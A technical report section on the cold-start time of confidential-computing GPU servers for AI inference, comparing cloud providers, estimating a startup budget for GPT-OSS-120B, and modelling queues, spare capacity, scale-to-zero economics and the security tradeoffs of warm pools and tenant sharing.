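Moving several users into one VM removes the hardware barrier between them. Shi and colleagues point out that all functions in CoFunc's VM share one memory encryption key, so anyone who obtained the key through a physical attack could read every function's data. A flaw in the shared kernel or monitor could also expose one user's data to another.

Memory sharing creates a further risk even if this software has no flaws. A malicious function may be able to time its own access to shared memory and tell which parts another function has used recently. CoFunc therefore doesn't let different customers share a template by default. If a model server followed the same rule, the snapshot would save memory only among one customer's own processes. Each customer would need a separate copy of the weights, and two copies of GPT-OSS-120B would need about 127 GB of GPU memory.

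None of the three platforms has solved the problem of where to run the GPU driver. The driver holds the keys for the encrypted path to the GPU, and part of it normally runs inside the guest's Linux kernel. Wallet and Reducio don't trust that kernel, and CoFunc moves Linux and its drivers out of the VM. All three would need a trusted place for the driver inside the VM, which would add a lot of code to the small trusted core that makes them attractive. Their monitors and kernels also control only the processor's memory, and Multi-Instance GPU isn't available in confidential mode, so users who share a GPU would have to rely on the driver and the inference engine to keep their data apart.

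Secret weights need another restriction, because a customer's own code could copy them out of the VM if it could read the shared template. The model owner would have to allow only approved inference software to use the template, and let customers reach the model only by sending it prompts.

Reducio's layers are easier to adapt to AI serving than its forking method. An operator could keep some VMs booted with an attested GPU, others with the inference engine started, and only the busiest with their weights loaded. In Reducio, moving a function to a lower layer frees memory that other functions can use at once. But unloading a model's weights leaves the GPU assigned to the same VM, so the operator saves nothing unless another model in that VM can use the GPU.

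## Autoscaling and scale to zero in deployed services

Autoscaling software adds servers when traffic rises and removes them when it falls. Scale to zero switches off every instance of a service while nobody is using it. Both work well only if a new server starts quickly. As robcronin (2026) points out on Microsoft's community site, the cold-start time of an ordinary GPU cluster determines how fast it can grow, whether it can scale to zero, and whether a service with few or irregular requests can cover its costs.

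Providers of confidential GPUs explain how to start a server but rarely say how long it takes. A search found no provider that publishes the time from ordering such a server to its first token, and none that documents a warm pool or automatic scale to zero for confidential GPUs.

### Google, Microsoft and Alibaba

Google rents out two kinds of machine with a confidential GPU, according to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*. They differ in how a customer can obtain them:

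| Machine | Hardware | On-demand | Spot | Flex-start | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 High | H100, Intel TDX | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| G4 (preview) | RTX PRO 6000, AMD SEV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A spot machine uses spare capacity that Google can take back at any time. With flex-start, the customer asks Google to enlarge a group of machines and sets how long each may run, from 10 minutes to 7 days, after which Google deletes it. A confidential H100 service on Google Cloud therefore can't avoid cold starts, even if its traffic is constant. With flex-start, the operator can at least order a replacement before the old machine expires, and pay for both while the new one loads.

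After the VM first boots, the customer has to log in, install the NVIDIA driver, turn on the Linux kernel's encryption functions for the driver, enable persistence mode and reboot before it is ready for confidential GPU work. Following these steps for every new server would mean waiting for two boots and a driver installation, but saving the finished setup as a disk image should avoid most of that wait. Google also offers Confidential Space, a locked-down system that runs a single container in a confidential VM. It can install the GPU driver through a launch option, but its GPU workloads are also limited to spot and flex-start, according to Google Cloud's *Deploy workloads*. Google gives no startup time for either method.

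On Azure, Microsoft offers a confidential machine with one 94 GB H100, 40 processor cores and 320 GiB of host memory. Microsoft doesn't support resizing it, and warns that a customer's quota is a credit limit, not a guarantee of capacity, so an autoscaler could stay within its quota and still fail to get a machine. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) lists Microsoft's own confidential inference service, which runs the speech-recognition model Whisper, as still in preview.

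Alibaba Cloud describes confidential model servers that run in Kubernetes pods, which are groups of containers that start together. Each new pod goes through its own attestation, key release and decryption, so an autoscaler that adds ten pods triggers all three steps ten times.

### Tinfoil, Phala and Cohere

Tinfoil runs customers' containers in confidential VMs with up to eight GPUs. According to Tinfoil's *Instance lifecycle*, the customer starts an instance with a Deploy command and switches it off with Stop. Stopping discards everything in memory, so the next Deploy boots a new VM.

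Stopping also removes the instance's DNS records, so a new request can't reach the instance and wake it. A customer who wanted scale to zero would need a separate, always-on front end to receive the first request and issue the Deploy command. Tinfoil's *Troubleshooting* gives 2 to 10 minutes as the typical time for a first deployment without a GPU. It has no figure for GPU instances, which also have to load a model.

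Tinfoil's documentation doesn't describe a platform that starts and stops instances in response to traffic, which is what "serverless" usually means. The company's launch announcement (Tinfoil, 2026) quotes a Berkeley researcher who says "Serverless enclaves have finally arrived!", but the researcher was praising how easy it is to deploy a container, which the documentation does support.

The same announcement claims that Azure and Google are the only major clouds with confidential GPU machines, that these machines have only one H100 each, and that they are hard to get. The first two claims may not have been accurate at the time, and Google's G4 preview and Alibaba's service have since made them out of date. The claim about availability is more plausible, because Google doesn't take reservations for its confidential H100s, but neither Google nor Microsoft publishes how often it turns customers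 away.

Startup time can also become downtime when an operator updates a server. Tinfoil's *Updating* describes two methods. For an instance with one GPU and no persistent storage, Tinfoil boots the new version alongside the old one and then switches traffic over. This requires a free GPU on the same host, and Tinfoil refuses the update without one. An eight-GPU instance fills its host, so Tinfoil has to stop it first, and users can't reach it until the new version has booted and loaded its model. A slow loader would add several minutes to each of these outages.

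Phala's advertising and documentation disagree about how quickly a customer can get GPU. Phala's *NVIDIA H200 with Full-Stack TEE* promises "Immediate Access", while the deployment guide from Phala puts provisioning at approximately one day. The minimum rental terms in Phala's *GPU TEE Marketplace* also suit long rentals better than autoscaling:

| GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Minimum rental | Smallest possible bill |
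|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.08 | 24 hours | $74 |
| H200 | $5.50 | 24 hours | $132 |
| B300 | $8.50 | 30 days | $6,120 |

Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, write that a scheduler can treat confidential GPUs as elastic capacity when a model takes 8.4 seconds to load, but not when it takes 287 seconds. That may be true of a GPU the operator already holds, but when a GPU takes a day to arrive, the difference between the two load times hardly matters.

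In September 2026, Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the confidential version costs no more than the ordinary one and that Intel's Trust Authority checks each VM when it boots. The article doesn't include a startup time. A dedicated deployment can't borrow spare capacity from another customer's, so somebody has to pay for its GPUs while they are idle.

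A Cohere director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report, but Kerner couldn't find out whether the check runs once at boot or again for each request. The difference matters because a full check took about two seconds in *OpenPcc*.

### A startup budget for GPT-OSS-120B

No provider publishes a complete startup time, so the best available estimate combines benchmark results from different machines. The estimate below is for GPT-OSS-120B on one GPU.

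| Step | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Allocate the GPU | 0–20 s | Zero if the GPU is ready; 10–20 s to activate a partition on a B300 server (Yin and Wang) |
| Boot the VM | 16–24 s | TDX guests with 64–256 GB of memory and no GPU (Misono and colleagues) |
| Start the GPU driver | Unknown | No published figure |
| Attest | 3.3 s | Cold run on an H100 server (*OpenPcc*) |
| Load the weights | 8.4 s or 287 s | Best and default loaders on a B300 (Yin and Wang) |
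| Initialise the engine | 60 s | Assumption, based on an ordinary A100 server |
| **Total, best loader** | **88–116 s** | |
| **Total, default loader** | **366–394 s** | |

The assumption for the engine comes from vLLM's own tests, in which restarting two small models took 38 and 58 seconds, nearly all of it spent on setup. A larger model on a confidential GPU could take longer.

The budget leaves out key release and decryption because anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B, but a secret model of the same size would need both. The lower total is also optimistic because Yin and Wang's files were probably already in memory. A newly booted VM would first have to read or download them and accept fresh memory to hold them.

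Attestation takes about 1% of the combined attestation and loading time with the default loader, and about 28% with the best one. Even with the best loader, though, it takes only 3 to 4% of total startup time. An operator who already uses that loader would gain more from shortening engine initialisation than from speeding up attestation.

Faster image downloads may not help much either. In robcronin's tests on an ordinary GPU server, removing compression from a container image made cold starts 1.35 times as fast with the lightweight engine llama.cpp but only 1.02 times as fast with vLLM, because vLLM's own startup took up most of the time.

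#### Compared with an ordinary server

NVIDIA recently reported cutting the startup time of GPT-OSS-120B on an ordinary GPU server by a factor of 21, to under 5 seconds, so the original cold start must have taken roughly 100 seconds. That is about equal to the confidential startup budget with the best loader and roughly a quarter of the budget with the default loader.

Other ordinary servers start much more slowly. *Cloudburst* reports that a cold start of the inference engine SGLang on a B200 took 695 seconds, including 531 for the weights. The test cleared every cache first, which rarely happens in practice except after a reboot. A newly booted confidential VM also has empty caches, so the comparison may be fairer than it seems. The other 164 seconds went to tasks such as importing Python libraries (21 seconds), tuning GPU routines and recording CUDA graphs. If engine initialisation also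 took 164 seconds on the confidential server, the total with the best loader would rise to between 192 and 220 seconds.

These results don't show how much of the delay confidential mode causes, because the ordinary and confidential tests used different machines, software and cache conditions. But the gap could widen, because ordinary servers may soon start in seconds using NVIDIA's Dynamo Snapshot, which saves a fully initialised engine and restores it on another server. The 5-second result comes from a prototype that reads the weights from eight SSDs in parallel while it restores the rest of the program. Dynamo Snapshot relies on CUDA's checkpoint function, which has not worked in confidential mode so far, so confidential servers still have to initialise the engine each time.

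### Requests that queue during a start

Suppose requests arrive faster than the running servers can answer them, by $e$ requests per second. If a new server takes $T$ seconds to start, the number of requests waiting when it becomes ready is

$$Q = e\,T$$

If requests arrive 2 per second faster than the service can handle them, about 574 queue during a 287-second weight load and about 17 during an 8.4-second one. But users have to wait for the whole startup, during which the queue reaches 176 to 232 requests with the fastest loader and 732 to 788 with the default one. The fastest loader loads the weights 34 times as fast as the default but shortens the queue only by a factor of about four.

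The queue doesn't disappear when the new server is ready. If that server can answer $m$ requests per second, clearing the backlog takes another

$$t_{\text{clear}} = \frac{e\,T}{m - e}$$

seconds. With $m = 3$ and $e = 2$, this is twice the startup time. A 100-second start then leads to about 5 minutes of delays in all, and a 380-second start to 19 minutes. Starting two servers at once would shorten the second phase considerably, because the backlog would shrink by 4 requests per second instead of 1. The calculation assumes that everyone keeps waiting. Some users will give up, which shortens the queue, but others will send their request again and lengthen it.

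#### How much spare capacity to keep

To avoid a queue altogether, an operator needs enough spare capacity to absorb the growth in demand while new servers start. If demand grows by $g$ requests per second every second, the spare capacity $R$ must be at least

$$R = g\,T$$

where $T$ should also include the time the autoscaling software takes to notice the rise. Suppose traffic grows by 3 requests per second each minute, so that $g$ is 0.05, and one server handles 3 requests per second. With a 100-second start, the operator needs 5 requests per second of spare capacity, or two servers. With a 380-second start, it needs 19, or seven servers. At Phala's hourly price for an H200, that is $11 against $38.50 an hour for GPUs that do nothing until traffic rises.

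An operator with no spare capacity pays a steeper penalty for slow starts. If demand begins to exceed capacity just as the operator orders a server, the queue when that server becomes ready is

$$Q = \frac{g\,T^2}{2}$$

In the same example, 250 requests are waiting after 100 seconds and about 3,600 after 380 seconds. A start that takes 3.8 times as long produces a queue 14 times as long, because the excess demand keeps growing during the start.

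These formulas are useful only when the operator can get a GPU promptly. If provisioning takes a day, the operator has to rent enough servers today for tomorrow's peak, and a faster loader won't reduce the number needed.

### When scale to zero pays

Switching off an idle server saves the rental cost during the gap before the next request. In return, the operator pays for the GPU while the server starts again, and the user has to wait. Let $G$ be the length of the gap, $p$ the hourly price of the server and $w$ the hourly value of the user's time. Scale to zero pays when

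$$p\,G > (p + w)\,T, \qquad \text{or} \qquad G > T\left(1 + \frac{w}{p}\right)$$

For an H200 at $5.50 an hour and a user whose time is worth $50 an hour, scale to zero is worthwhile only if the gap is at least about ten times the startup time. That is 17 minutes for a 100-second start and 64 minutes for a 380-second start. If three such users are waiting at once, the threshold for the 100-second start rises to 47 minutes. For an overnight job, nobody is waiting, so $w$ is close to zero and scale to zero saves money as soon as the gap exceeds the startup time.

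The operator usually doesn't know how long a gap between requests will last. A simple rule is to keep the server on for the break-even time, when idling has cost as much as a cold start, and then switch it off. If the next request arrives before then, keeping the server on was the best choice. Otherwise, the operator pays for both the idle time and a cold start, so the total is at most twice the cost with perfect foresight.

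Minimum rental terms can eliminate the savings from scaling to zero. A customer who rents a Phala H200 by the day and uses it for ten minutes still pays the full day's price of $132. Switching it off would save money only if the service went unused for whole days, and the customer would then have to order the next GPU about a day before anyone needed it. B300s have a 30-day minimum, so scaling to zero makes sense only for idle periods measured in months.

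Even for ordinary endpoints, Hugging Face generally advises against scale to zero in applications that need quick responses, according to the forum thread *Inference Endpoint Hanging in "Initializing"*. Hugging Face warns in its guide that waking an endpoint can take a few minutes. A request that arrives in the meantime may get an error, so the application has to retry.

### Ways to keep servers ready

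An operator who can't accept the full startup delay can shorten it in four main ways. The remaining wait listed below for each is based on the budget for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Method | Remaining wait | Who shares the idle cost | Security effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm pool with the model loaded | None | Users of one model | Weights stay decrypted while the server is idle |
| VM booted and attested, with no model | 68 s or 347 s | All models that can use the pool | Idle VMs hold no secret weights or prompts |
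| Weights kept in the VM's host memory | About 6–11 s | Models in the same VM | Models share one protected VM |
| One instance for several tenants | None while it runs | All tenants | Software has to keep the tenants apart |

#### Warm pools

A server that keeps its model loaded responds fastest but costs the most. Nobody else can use its GPU while it is idle, and one idle H200 costs $3,960 for 30 days at Phala's on-demand price, or $3,168 at its reserved price.

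A warm server is also a target for as long as it runs, because it holds decrypted weights and the keys to its encrypted connections. Any flaw in its software stays exploitable until the operator replaces the server. Some key-release policies also require idle servers to keep renewing their permission. The operator therefore has to maintain the pool and restart all of it after a security update to the measured image.

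#### Booting and attesting before assigning a model

An operator can keep a few VMs booted, with their GPUs attested and a generic loader running, and choose a model only when a request arrives. The user then doesn't have to wait for allocation, boot and first attestation, which take 19 to 47 seconds in the budget. That saves between about a fifth and two-fifths of the total wait with the best loader, but at most 12% with the default loader, so the operator should improve the loader first.

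Each GPU in a shared pool costs as much per hour as one in a warm pool, but fewer may be enough. If ten rarely used models each had a warm H200, the idle cost would be $55 an hour. A shared pool of two would cost $11 an hour, and would be enough as long as no more than two models needed a new server at the same time.

This arrangement can also be safer than a warm pool. The operator can follow the order of steps in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* but delay key release until the VM has to serve a model, so an idle VM has no weights for an attacker to steal.

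A VM that attests early still needs a later check. OpenPcc's tokens last only five minutes, so a VM that has waited for an hour needs new evidence before it receives a key. Repeating the attestation would take about two seconds, which is most of the time that the early check saved. The main benefit of attesting early is that the operator finds a faulty or misconfigured machine before a user is waiting for it.

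The server must also prove which model it loaded. Tinfoil puts the root hash of the weights into the configuration that attestation covers at boot, so the operator must choose the model before the VM starts. With a pool of unassigned VMs, the operator would have to record the choice later, perhaps through a second round of attestation like the one in *EnclaveX*. After a VM has served one customer, the operator should destroy it and boot a new one instead of returning it to the pool, because it may still hold the customer's data.

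#### Keeping weights resident

If one VM serves several models, it can keep all their weights in memory and avoid loading them from files. Switching between models is fastest when the weights are in GPU memory. Two models the size of GPT-OSS-120B fit on an H200 but leave only about 14 GB for running requests, while four on a B300 leave about 34 GB. Either amount would limit how many requests the server can process at once.

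Host memory is cheaper than GPU memory, and Azure's confidential H100 machine could hold four such models there with more than 80 GiB to spare. Copying one to the GPU would take about 11 seconds at the speed Tan and colleagues measured on an H100, or about 6 seconds at the B300's speed. vLLM's sleep mode would avoid repeating most of the engine setup, if it works in confidential mode.

All of these weights stay decrypted inside one VM, which is reasonable when they belong to the same owner. Two competing developers would probably not accept it, because a flaw in the shared inference software could expose both models.

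#### Sharing an instance between tenants

The cheapest remedy is to let several customers share a running server. If ten customers each send one request an hour, evenly spaced, the server receives one every six minutes. That is well below the 17-minute break-even gap, so it makes sense to leave the server on. An H200 then costs each customer $0.55 an hour instead of $5.50, and nobody waits for a cold start.

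The hardware still protects all ten customers from the provider, but no longer from each other. Putting each customer in a separate container doesn't restore that protection. Microsoft states that all pods on a confidential Kubernetes machine in Azure share the same trust boundary.

Inference engines create a further risk when they reuse cached results from earlier prompts to save time. OpenPcc cites research showing that a shared cache can leak one user's prompt to another. Its server deletes each request's prompt and cached results before returning the answer. This prevents the leak, but the server has to recompute the opening of a long prompt even if the same user just sent it. An operator could instead keep a separate cache for each customer, which would preserve more of the speed but rely on the engine to keep the caches separate.
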